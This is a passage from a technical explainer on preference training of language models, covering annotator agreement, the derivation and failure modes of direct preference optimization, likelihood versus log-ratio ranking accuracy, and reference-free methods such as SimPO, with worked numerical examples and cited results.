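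*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) did the opposite and excluded pairs of reports whose quality scores were more than 10 points apart on a 100-point scale. Its three annotators, all with PhDs, agreed only 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussing their disagreements. Discussion may correct oversights, but it may also lead people to give up real preferences. The 85% figure measures how predictable the final labels are, not how much a new group of readers would agree.

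Careless annotation lowers agreement as well, and a dataset with one label per pair gives no direct way to tell it from honest disagreement. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose an indirect one for chatbot users who occasionally choose between two answers. In their model, a fully attentive user prefers the first answer with probability p, and a less attentive one with probability

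1/2 + t · (p − 1/2)

where t runs from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for full attention. The assumption of 10% random answers by Christiano and colleagues is the case t = 0.9. Carelessness of this kind never changes which response the majority prefers, but it pulls every probability toward one half. At p = 0.8 and t = 0.5, the probability falls to 0.65 and the lowest possible error on that pair rises from 0.20 to 0.35.

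It can also turn preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model into ones that don't. If A scores 2 higher than B and B scores 2 higher than C, the log-odds under the model are 2 for each of those pairs and 4 for A against C. With t = 0.9, they become 1.68, 1.68 and 2.65, so the first two no longer sum to the third.

To estimate t, Cai and Li pair an answer from a stronger language model with one from a weaker model. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while random clickers choose each half the time. In simulations with 400 users, removing the 20% ranked as least attentive improved the language models trained on the remaining labels. But all the attentive simulated users shared the preferences of a single reward model. A real user who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look inattentive, and the filter would remove that person's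 preferences from the data.

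## The log-ratio score of direct preference optimization

RLHF uses the reward model only to train the language model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that developers can skip the reward model and fit the language model to the comparisons directly. This works because any language model, together with a reference model, already defines a scoring function.

### From reward to log-ratio

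The derivation starts from the goal of RLHF. Let r(x, y) be a reward function and π(y|x) the language model's probability of response y to prompt x. The reference model, usually a copy of the language model from before preference training, has probabilities π_ref(y|x). RLHF looks for the π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where the responses y come from π. The KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from the reference model, and β sets the price of moving. Developers include this penalty because a reward model is only reliable on responses like those in its training data, and because without it the language model may end up giving one high-scoring answer every time.

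The KL divergence is the mean of log(π/π_ref) over responses from π. Dividing the whole expression by −β therefore turns the problem into minimizing

E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β]

Now define a new distribution,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. In terms of π*, the quantity to minimize is

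KL(π, π*) − log Z(x)

Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are equal. The best model is therefore π*, whose probabilities are the reference probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled to sum to 1.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since there are far too many possible responses to add up. But the formula also works in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

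r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards:

r(x, y) − r(x, y') = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π*(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x))

Here are the numbers for a prompt with three possible responses and β = 1:

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Best probability | β log(π*/π_ref) |
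|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.39 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.69 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.26 | −0.64 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 1.9, whose logarithm is 0.64. Each number in the last column is the reward minus 0.64 (up to rounding), so the differences between responses are the same in both columns.

DPO uses this quantity as its scoring function. The log-ratio score of a response is

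h(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

and the DPO loss is the ordinary logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−w·Δh)), on the difference between two such scores. So DPO is logistic training of a scoring function whose parameters are those of the language model itself. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so a score difference takes four such sums, one for each response under each model. The language model does not have to write anything during training.

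At the start of training the two models are identical, so every score is zero and the loss on every pair is 0.69. The loss gradient pushes log π up for the preferred response and down for the other, and both pushes are multiplied by 1 − σ(Δh), the same factor as in a reward model. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the language model could degenerate. In their experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than reinforcement learning did and was at least as good at summarization and dialogue.

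### When both responses become less likely

Suppose β = 0.1 and training lowers the preferred response's log-probability from −50 to −52 and the rejected response's from −45 to −60. The scores are then 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2 and 0.1 × (−15) = −1.5, a difference of 1.3. The loss has fallen from 0.69 to about 0.24 and the ranking is correct, even though the preferred response is about seven times less likely than before training.

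The loss depends only on the difference, so this does not affect it. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call the problem likelihood underdetermination, meaning that adding the same constant to both log-probabilities leaves the loss unchanged. If we add 12 to both, the preferred response ends at −40 and the other at −48. The scores become 1.0 and −0.3, so the difference is still 1.3, but the preferred response has now gained probability. Guo and colleagues suggest that the log-probabilities tend to drift down because earlier training has made both responses far more likely than random text, and further training partly undoes this. Once the difference is large, the factor 1 − σ(Δh) is close to zero and nothing pushes them back up.

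The gradient step also helps to explain the fall. Suppose the model has two parameters, and the gradient of the score is (1, 1) for the preferred response and (3, 1) for the other. DPO moves the parameters along the difference, (1, 1) − (3, 1) = (−2, 0). To first order, the preferred response's score changes in proportion to 1 × (−2) = −2 and the other's to 3 × (−2) = −6. The score difference grows by 4, but both scores fall. This can happen whenever the two responses depend on the same parameters, as similar texts do. It can also happen in a reward model, where it is harmless because the level of the scores has no meaning, but in DPO a lower score means that the model is less likely to write the response.

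Suppose DPO has reached a well-behaved minimum of its loss, and we add one more record, with a very small weight, in which y beats y'. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) prove that the score of y minus the score of y' is at least as large at the new minimum as it was before. There is no such guarantee for the score or the probability of y alone. Their condition for individual scores involves a matrix with a row and a column for every possible response, in which no entry may exceed the diagonal entry of its row. They consider this condition highly unlikely to hold for a language model. In their experiments with six Llama models on UltraFeedback, single gradient steps sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the score of each response, whether it was the preferred one or not.

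Any probability that the two responses lose must go to others. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three responses, A, B and C, whose reference probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The only training record prefers B to A. If A and B both lose probability, C gains it, although nobody has judged C. These large probabilities exaggerate the direct effect. A response with a log-probability of −45 starts with about a 3 in 10²⁰ chance of appearing, so the probability it loses is negligible. The greater concern is that the same parameter changes may also make similar good responses less likely.

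Im and colleagues found that a few tokens account for much of the fall in the likelihood of preferred responses. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO, the log-probability of most tokens had changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in each response had typically dropped by about 10. A response can therefore become thousands of times less likely because of one token, while the model still writes the rest much as before. This helps explain why DPO often improves a model's writing even as the likelihood of preferred responses falls.

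Guo and colleagues traced the problem to an implicit part of the loss. They proved that the expected DPO loss has the same gradient as the sum of two terms. The first raises the log-probability of responses that win more than half of their comparisons and lowers that of the rest. The second penalizes score differences between any two responses, regardless of which won, and so keeps the model close to the reference model. This penalty needs no labels and should cover all possible responses, but in practice DPO computes it only on the labeled pairs, where it too depends only on score differences and leaves the level of the probabilities undetermined. Their method, PRO, treats all unlabeled responses as one large response, whose probability is 1 minus the total of the labeled ones, and includes it in the penalty. This determines the level with almost no extra computation, and PRO performed at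 least as well as DPO.

Im and colleagues instead add a penalty when the combined probability of the two responses, adjusted for length, moves away from its reference value. With this penalty, the preferred responses kept roughly their original likelihood during DPO training on UltraFeedback. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, and more than 9% on general benchmarks. Their version of DPO also divides log-probabilities by response length, so the penalty may not account for all of the gains.

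### What the sign of the score difference means

For a reward model, a positive score difference means that the model rates y above y'. For DPO it means something less direct. As Wills and colleagues point out, Δh is positive exactly when

π(y|x)/π(y'|x) > π_ref(y|x)/π_ref(y'|x)

The log-ratio score predicts that the annotator prefers y to y' if training has raised the probability of y relative to y'. Wills and colleagues call the accuracy of these predictions contextual preference accuracy, with half credit for a comparison if training did not change the two responses' relative probability. The reference model always has a contextual preference accuracy of 50%, however good its answers are, because all of its scores are zero.

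The measure can therefore disagree with a ranking by the probability that the model writes each response. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response from −45 to −46 and leaves the other at −60. The score difference is −0.1, which counts as an error, although the model is still more than a million times as likely to write the preferred response. The opposite case is more common in discussions of DPO. If the preferred response goes from −50 to −52 and the other from −45 to −48, the score difference is +0.1 and the ranking counts as correct, but the model is still 55 times as likely to write the worse response.

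Even perfect training can leave the worse response more likely. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the solution of the RLHF problem as

log π*(y|x) − log π*(y'|x) = log π_ref(y|x) − log π_ref(y'|x) + [r(x, y) − r(x, y')]/β

With β = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.3 in favor of the better response adds 3 to its log-probability minus that of the worse response. If this gap starts at −5, it ends at −2, and the worse response is still about seven times as likely.

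Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are not equivalent on such pairs, which seems too strong. The derivation of DPO does not assume that π* makes the preferred response more likely. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the language model can represent any distribution, the two methods have the same solution, and under it the worse response remains more likely. Their stronger point is that a developer may not want this solution, and their alternative adds an explicit constraint that the better response be more likely.

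Wills and colleagues themselves warn that contextual preference accuracy does not establish that a model's responses have improved. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) shows this directly in training on HH-RLHF. As the model moved further from the reference model, its accuracy on new pairs kept rising, but the win rate of its responses against the reference model's peaked and then fell. DPO did better than reinforcement learning with a reward model at the same KL divergence while the model was still close to the reference model, and the decline came only with longer training. A developer who used accuracy to decide when to stop would therefore stop too late.

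### Reward functions that the language model cannot represent

Rafailov and colleagues proved that for every reward function, there is some distribution π whose log-ratio score equals the reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt, so DPO loses no generality. But a language model has a fixed number of parameters and cannot represent every distribution over responses. Its log-ratio scores therefore form a limited hypothesis set, and the true reward may lie outside it.

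Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, studied what happens then. Like any logistic training, DPO settles on the closest fit within the set, and which fit is closest depends on the comparison distribution, even if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the data are unlimited. (Wills and colleagues study a separate obstacle, preferences that no score can reproduce.)

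Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 3 and 1, so the true order is B, A, C. The language model has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0 and gives each response a probability of one third. The log-ratio scores then satisfy

h(A) − h(C) = h(C) − h(B) = βθ

so C always lies halfway between A and B. The model can produce the order A, C, B or the order B, C, A, but never the true one. With β = 1, DPO gives these results:

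| Comparisons in the data | Fitted θ | Order of scores | Mean reward of the model's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all between A and C | 1 | A, C, B | 1.85 |
| Equally many of each pair | −0.43 | B, C, A | 2.17 |
| Nearly all between A and B | −0.5 | B, C, A | 2.20 |

The reference model has a mean reward of 2. If the data consist mostly of comparisons between A and C, DPO correctly learns to rank A above C, but in this model any change that raises A above C also pushes B below both. The preference between A and B reverses, B becomes the least likely response even though it is the best, and the model is worse than before training. When the other two pairs are equally common, the reversal happens when comparisons of A and C make up more than about 65% of the data.

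Gopalan and colleagues contrast this with RLHF, which can never lower the mean reward here if it starts from the correct reward function. That condition favors RLHF, because a reward model also has a limited hypothesis set and can miss the true reward. The comparison supports only the narrower conclusion that RLHF can use a reward model that represents more than the language model does, whereas DPO uses one set of parameters as both reward model and policy. How much this matters for a model with billions of parameters has to be tested empirically, since the example has only one parameter.

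The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds a trainable number to the score of every response in the training data. Without restrictions, these numbers could fit the labels on their own and the language model would learn nothing. A penalty therefore confines them to adjustments that would not change the solution of the RLHF problem, which in the example means that A and B must get the same extra number. The rewards 2, 3 and 1 then split into log-ratio scores of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 and extra numbers of 2.5, 2.5 and 1. The fit is exact for every pair, so the result no longer depends on which pairs annotators compared most often. The language model moves toward B, to θ = −1/(2β), which is also the RLHF solution when β is large.

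Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, which contains difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and chemistry. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on preference pairs made from MMLU-Pro, accuracy on held-out questions was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. They also measured how often each model assigned a higher likelihood to the better response in RewardBench 2. Training on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO raised this rate by 32% relative to the Llama model before this training, and DPO raised it by 14%. For the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, AuxDPO raised the rate by 18%, while DPO lowered it by 8%.

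These are large gains, but they do not show that a limited hypothesis set was the problem. An extra number for each training response could also absorb the effect of a wrong label, which would help even if the model could represent the true reward.

### Log-ratio scores and reward models on new pairs

A developer with a preference dataset and a language model can train either kind of scoring function, and published models suggest that the reward model usually ranks new pairs better. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 scoring methods on responses that differ in style, using prompts that each call for a particular style. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a different answer from a request to explain it to teenagers at a safety workshop. A reward model built on Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B picked the right response in 62.7% of pairs, and the DPO version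 of the same model did so in 55.4%. They picked the best of four responses 39.3% and 31.1% of the time, respectively, compared with 25% for guessing.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, ran a more controlled comparison. They trained both kinds of scoring function from the same six language models, with the same data and the same logistic loss, so that only the formula for the score differed. Averaged over the six models, the accuracies were:

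| Training data | Test pairs | Reward model | Log-ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Math problems from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

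A log-ratio score can rank responses accurately even when its language model cannot write good ones. This counts against a popular explanation for the weakness of log-ratio scores, which is that a DPO model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognize them, and writing is harder. Razin and colleagues tested the explanation with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard. The log-ratio score picked the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the reward model, yet the same language model failed to produce a single correct route. This is possible because the score depends on the relative change in a response's probability. With β = 0.1, a response that becomes ten times as likely gains 0.23 in score, even if its probability has only risen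 from one in a trillion to one in a hundred billion.

Their explanation is that log-ratio scores depend more on the exact words of a response. A reward model computes its score from a representation of the whole text, which is similar for two texts with the same meaning. A language model computes a probability for each token, and its last layer has a separate list of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose all responses are one token long and training changes only this layer. A DPO step on an example where "yes" is preferred to "no" then changes only the weights for those two tokens. If "sure" and "nope" never appear in the training data, the difference between their scores stays at zero however long training lasts, so accuracy on unseen words is 50%.

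With longer responses, the log-ratio score can do worse than guessing. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained models to prefer agreement. Reward models and log-ratio scores both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward models were still perfect, but the log-ratio scores were right only 2% of the time. Raising the probability of one word can lower the probability of other words that fit the same place, including its synonyms, so the score of a paraphrase of a preferred response can fall.

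This account fits the large gap on math problems from another benchmark and the gap on UltraFeedback's own test pairs, which resemble the training pairs in meaning but not in wording. It does not explain why log-ratio scores trained on UltraFeedback did ten points better on math and code, and Razin and colleagues leave that question open. After training on RewardMATH, the log-ratio scores had no such advantage on general chat and code, where both kinds of score performed close to chance.

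## Ranking by likelihood instead of by log-ratio

Besides the log-ratio, a developer can score a response by its log-likelihood, which is the log of the probability that the trained language model assigns to it. This score needs no reference model. A third option is to divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens in the response.

Take a pair with β = 0.1. DPO raises the log-probability of the preferred response from −50 to −48 and lowers that of the other response from −40 to −42. Suppose the preferred response has 60 tokens and the other has 40. The trained model then gives these scores:

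| Scoring function | Preferred response | Other response | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 0.2 | −0.2 | Correct |
| Log-likelihood | −48 | −42 | Wrong |
| Log-likelihood per token | −0.80 | −1.05 | Correct |

The log-ratio difference is 0.4, so the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.51. But the model is still about 400 times as likely to write the worse response as the better one, down from 22,000 times before training. Dividing the log-probabilities by length restores the correct order only because the preferred response is longer. If the lengths were swapped, the averages would be −1.2 for the preferred response and −0.7 for the other, and the ranking would be wrong again. The accuracy of a DPO model therefore depends on which score is used to rank the responses.

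### Likelihood accuracy of published models

Many researchers had assumed that preference training makes a model more likely to write the preferred response than the rejected one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, showed that it mostly doesn't. They measured likelihood accuracy, which they call ranking accuracy, on samples from common preference datasets, and most of the tuned models they tested scored below 60%. The table gives their results on AlpacaFarm, a dataset with four human votes for each pair. The "idealized" columns contain their estimates of what perfect training would achieve:

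| Model | Likelihood accuracy | Median idealized | Accuracy per token | Median idealized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

Length is the main reason likelihood accuracy is below the 50% expected from guessing. Every token multiplies the probability of a response by a number below 1, so longer responses tend to be less likely, but people tend to prefer them. On the Reddit comparisons in SHP, likelihood accuracy was 23% to 25%. GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with no preference training, and Llama 2 7B Chat both had a likelihood accuracy of 40.2% on AlpacaFarm, although Llama 2 7B Chat gives much better answers.

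Chen and colleagues also tested the models that were trained with DPO to produce Zephyr and Tulu 2. DPO raised likelihood accuracy on AlpacaFarm from 41.5% to 42.1% for Zephyr and from 41.9% to 42.1% for Tulu 2. Per-token accuracy fell by 0.2 points for Zephyr and rose by 0.2 points for Tulu 2. These differences are too small to distinguish from noise.

The exception was a set of synthetic instructions, on which Zephyr reached 95% per token. The Llama 2 base model already reached 94%, so preference training explains little of that result. The results on UltraFeedback look much worse, at 1% to 4%, because Chen and colleagues required the model to put all four responses to a prompt in exactly the right order. Random guessing would do this for one prompt in 24.

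### Idealized accuracy

Since even perfect training can leave the worse response more likely, Chen and colleagues used the exact solution of the RLHF problem to find the best attainable figure. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference in that solution is the log-odds of the preference. If a share α of raters prefer y to y', this gives

log π*(y|x) − log π*(y'|x) = log π_ref(y|x) − log π_ref(y'|x) + (1/β) · log(α/(1 − α))

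The idealized accuracy is the share of pairs for which the right-hand side is positive, where y is the response most raters preferred. We can compute it without training, from only the reference model's probabilities, the votes and β.

Suppose the reference model favors the wrong response by 10, and three of four raters prefer the right one. The last term is then (log 3)/β. It equals about 11 when β = 0.1, just enough to correct the order, but only about 1.1 when β = 1, which leaves the order wrong. When all four raters agree, α is 1 and the formula gives infinity, so Chen and colleagues replaced the zero share of dissenting votes with 0.001. Because they did not know β for every model, they computed the idealized accuracy for five values from 0.01 to 10 and reported the minimum, median and maximum.

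They call the shortfall from this figure the alignment gap, and it ranges from 19 to 59 points at the median. There are several reasons to think these numbers are too large. If 80% of people prefer a response, four raters will all choose it 41% of the time, and when they do, the formula treats the preference as 99.9% certain. With β = 0.1, this raises the last term from 14 to 69.

The reported minimum for plain likelihood is also hard to reconcile with the formula. At β = 10 the last term is at most 0.69, so it can correct only pairs that the reference model misranks by less than that. Zephyr's reference model ranked 41.5% of pairs correctly, yet the reported minimum for Zephyr is 90%. To reach 90%, the reference model would have to misrank about half of all pairs by less than 0.69, which is implausible for the log-probabilities of whole responses.

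The per-token figures have a different problem. Chen and colleagues put length-normalized likelihoods into the same formula, but the normalizing constant Z(x) no longer cancels when the two log-probabilities are divided by different lengths. These problems make it uncertain how much of the shortfall better training could remove, but they don't affect the measured accuracies of 40% to 54%.

### How low the loss must go

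For a single pair, Chen and colleagues worked out exactly how low the DPO loss must be before the likelihood order is correct. Let y be the preferred response, and let c be the reference model's log-probability gap in favor of the wrong one:

c = log π_ref(y'|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

Let m be the trained model's gap in favor of the right one, log π(y|x) − log π(y'|x). The difference between the log-ratio scores is then β(m + c), so the DPO loss is

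−log σ(β(m + c))

This falls steadily as m rises. Likelihood ranks the pair correctly if m is at least zero (counting a tie as correct), and at m = 0 the loss is −log σ(βc). The ranking is therefore correct if and only if

DPO loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

With β = 0.1 the thresholds are:

| Reference gap c in favor of the wrong response | Highest loss with a correct likelihood ranking | Predicted preference probability at that loss |
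|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.313 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.993 |

If the reference model already favors the right response by 10, the loss can rise from its starting value of 0.693 to 1.313 before the wrong response becomes more likely. The pair at the start of this section has c = 10 and a loss of 0.51, so its likelihood order is still wrong. For a pair with c = 50, the order becomes correct only when the loss falls to about a hundredth of its starting value.

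The last column connects the threshold to idealized accuracy. At the minimum of the expected loss, the predicted probability equals the true preference probability η, so the likelihood order is correct only if η is at least σ(βc). If 80% of people prefer y, DPO with β = 0.1 can reverse a reference gap of up to 13.9. If the gap is larger, a model that fits the preferences perfectly still ranks the pair wrongly by likelihood.

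Chen and colleagues proved a similar result for identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO that penalizes the squared distance between the log-ratio difference and a fixed target. If c exceeds the target, a model with zero loss always gives the dispreferred response the higher likelihood.

### Few rankings flip during training

To measure how often training changes the order, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds for each. They followed 1,000 training pairs and checked which the reference model had ranked correctly by likelihood. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs had flipped to the correct order when validation loss reached its minimum. The loss had fallen mostly because the score differences grew on pairs that were already in the right order. Likelihood accuracy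 improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

The pairs with a large reference gap had much longer responses than the easy pairs, which more often had a clearly better response. Some of the pairs that did not flip may therefore have had doubtful labels, in which case not flipping them did no harm.

Higher likelihood accuracy did not reliably mean better answers either. At several points during Pythia's training, Chen and colleagues generated 500 responses and had GPT-4 compare them with the reference model's. Likelihood accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the weights moved further from their starting point, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though test loss was still improving.

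They then multiplied the reference model's term in the loss by a constant between 0 and 2. At 0, the loss trains the log-likelihood as the score, and at 1 it is ordinary DPO. Accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction only when the constant was 1.25 or more, values that keep the model closer to the reference. *Ultra-DPO* found the same kind of divergence between log-ratio accuracy and win rate, so switching scores does not give developers a safe signal for when to stop training.

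### Which order matters

Chen and colleagues consider likelihood accuracy more important in practice than log-ratio accuracy because users receive text sampled from the model, not from its ratio to a reference model. They describe the low accuracies as a fundamental flaw in RLHF and DPO, but do not recommend likelihood accuracy as a measure of a model's quality.

The other view is that DPO was never designed to produce this order. Wills and colleagues argue that log-ratio accuracy is the accuracy that matches DPO's objective. On this view, a wrong likelihood order can result from deliberately keeping the model close to the reference model.

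The argument from sampling is also weaker than it looks, because users will almost certainly never see either response in the opening pair word for word. Their experience depends on the total probability of all good responses compared with that of all bad ones. The likelihood ranking of two particular texts is weak evidence about this comparison, especially if their lengths differ. A likelihood accuracy of 42% therefore does not mean that the model gives the worse kind of answer 58% of the time.

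The log-ratio is usually better than likelihood at predicting which response people prefer. *RewardBench* (2024) compares the two on 14 DPO models. Overall, all of them scored between 4.5 and 18 points lower when they ranked responses by likelihood, without the reference model. Tulu 2 DPO 7B, for example, fell from 76.1% to 61.3%. The drops were largest on safety, while most models did slightly better on reasoning without the reference. Length is unlikely to explain the drops, because the benchmark's preferred responses are about as long as the rejected ones or shorter.

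The log-ratio, however, requires the right reference model. In the RewardBench experiments, accuracy fell to about chance with a similar but different one. Some developers do not document which reference model they used. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, handles a missing reference model by setting its probability to 1 for every response, and *Reward Auditor* (2025) does the same. The log-ratio score then becomes β times the log-likelihood, so two accuracies labelled "DPO reward" may come from different scoring functions.

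### Scores without a reference model

If likelihood is the order that matters, a developer can train it directly. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, used the plain log-likelihood log π(y|x) as the score. Their loss for a preferred response y and a rejected response y' is

max(0, δ − log π(y|x) + log π(y'|x)) − λ log π(y_target|x)

The first part of the loss is zero once the log-likelihood of the preferred response exceeds that of the other response by at least δ, which is set to 1. The second part decreases as the model assigns a higher likelihood to a target text, such as a human-written summary. This keeps the model close to its starting point without a second copy of the weights in memory.

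Zhao and colleagues trained on the Reddit summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. When Zhao's team used those comparisons directly, the loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer. At the checkpoint they selected, summaries averaged 41 words, up from 24 before preference training. They suspected that the cause was training on summaries written by other models. Training was stable when they sampled new summaries from their own model and had a separate ranking model choose the winners, though these summaries still averaged about 38 words.

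The score itself may have contributed. Suppose a model assigns an average log-probability of −1 per token, and annotators prefer an 80-token response to a 50-token one. The log-likelihoods are −80 and −50. If the shorter response stays where it is, the longer one must rise to an average of −0.625 per token just to draw level, which makes each of its tokens about 45% more likely on average. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, argue that this pressure inflates the probability of long texts and can ruin the model's writing. Their score divides by the number of tokens n:

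h(x, y) = (β/n) · log π(y|x)

SimPO applies the logistic loss to the difference between two such scores, after subtracting a margin. On AlpacaEval 2, a Mistral 7B model trained with SimPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 21.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 15.1% for DPO. Without the division, SimPO's win rate was 11.9%, and the model produced long, repetitive text.

Meng and colleagues also found that, in almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that DPO's log-ratio ranked correctly, the preferred response had a lower per-token likelihood than the rejected one. SimPO removes this mismatch because its score is the per-token likelihood. It also cut training time by about 20% and memory use by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation.

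Their claim that the score matches the quantity that guides generation is only approximately true. Beam search, which keeps several partial responses and extends the best ones, often ranks them by per-token likelihood. But ordinary sampling draws each token from the model's probabilities without normalizing for length, and Chen and colleagues note that nobody knows how to sample from a length-normalized likelihood. The better results may come more from controlling length than from any match with sampling.

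Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with a range of other methods. These include R-DPO, which adds a length term to DPO, and CPO, RRHF and ORPO, which use no reference model. In the table, π and π_ref stand for the two models' probabilities of the response, and p is the per-token likelihood, exp((1/n) log π):

| Method | Score of a response | Training loss | Order of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β log(π/π_ref) | Logistic | Log-ratio |
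| IPO | log(π/π_ref) | Squared distance from a target | Log-ratio |
| R-DPO | β log(π/π_ref) + αn | Logistic | Log-ratio, adjusted for length |
| SLiC-HF | log π | Hinge with a margin, plus likelihood of a target text | Likelihood |
| CPO | β log π | Logistic, plus likelihood of the preferred response | Likelihood |
| RRHF | (1/n) log π | Hinge, plus likelihood of the preferred response | Likelihood per token |
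| ORPO | log(p/(1 − p)) | Logistic, plus likelihood of the preferred response | Likelihood per token |
| SimPO | (β/n) log π | Logistic with a margin | Likelihood per token |

A hinge loss, as in SLiC-HF, is zero once the preferred response leads by a large enough margin and increases linearly as the lead falls below that margin. ORPO's score, like SimPO's, is a strictly increasing function of the per-token likelihood, so the two scores have the same ranking error on any given model. Training with ORPO and SimPO produces different models because their losses differ.

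### Work on the gap since 2025

Researchers still disagree about whether ranking by likelihood is equivalent to ranking by the training score. *AMaPO* (2025), which proposes another variant of DPO, uses likelihood accuracy as its main tool of analysis. It treats this as equivalent to the accuracy of the training score for the vast majority of DPO-style methods, on the grounds that each score is an increasing function of the log-likelihood. This does not establish equivalence for DPO, because the function depends on the reference probability, which differs between the two responses. The pair at the start of this section is a counterexample. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), by contrast, describes violations of the likelihood order as frequent in DPO.

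Using a better reference model helps with the gap less than one might expect. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, computed reference gaps on UltraFeedback for three versions of Llama 3 8B. Even the version trained with SimPO favored the wrong response in about 45% of pairs.

On such pairs, DPO's gradient weakens before the likelihood order is correct, which Yuan and colleagues call premature satisfaction. Their method, HyPO, keeps the reference gap when the reference model ranks the pair correctly and sets it to zero otherwise. The loss therefore depends on β(m + min(c, 0)) instead of β(m + c). For the opening pair, where m is −6 and c is 10, this changes the value from 0.4 to −0.6 and raises the factor that scales the gradient from 0.40 to 0.65. The loss on this pair now falls below 0.69 only when the likelihood order is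 correct.

This quantity is no longer a difference between two scores. If annotators had preferred the other response, HyPO would compute −0.4 for the pair, whereas a difference between scores would give +0.6. Because HyPO's treatment of the reference gap depends on the label, it can be used to train a model but not to rank new responses. To rank those, a developer still has to compute one of the usual scores from the trained model.

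With identical settings, HyPO raised likelihood accuracy on held-out pairs from 55.9% to 60.4%, and its responses beat DPO's in 55.9% of comparisons. Yuan and colleagues report larger gains on chat benchmarks, averaging 41% relative to DPO, but those runs also used a stronger reference model and a fixed margin. When they removed both additions in tests on Llama 3, about half of the improvement over DPO remained.

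A likelihood accuracy of 60.4% still leaves about four pairs in ten in the wrong order. Training more strongly on these pairs also does harm when the labels are unreliable. If the reference model assigns a higher likelihood to the better response but the annotator chose the worse one, HyPO ignores the reference model's correct ranking and trains more strongly on the wrong label.

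## Near-synonymous responses: does a low training loss mean few ranking errors?

Every training method described so far lowers a smooth surrogate loss in the hope that ranking error will fall with it. The two can disagree. Suppose a dataset consists of two equally common pairs, and annotators always prefer the first response in each. One scoring function puts both pairs in the right order by a narrow lead. Another has a wide lead on one pair and gets the other slightly wrong:

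| Score differences | Logistic loss on each pair | Mean logistic loss | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.644 and 0.644 | 0.644 | 0% |
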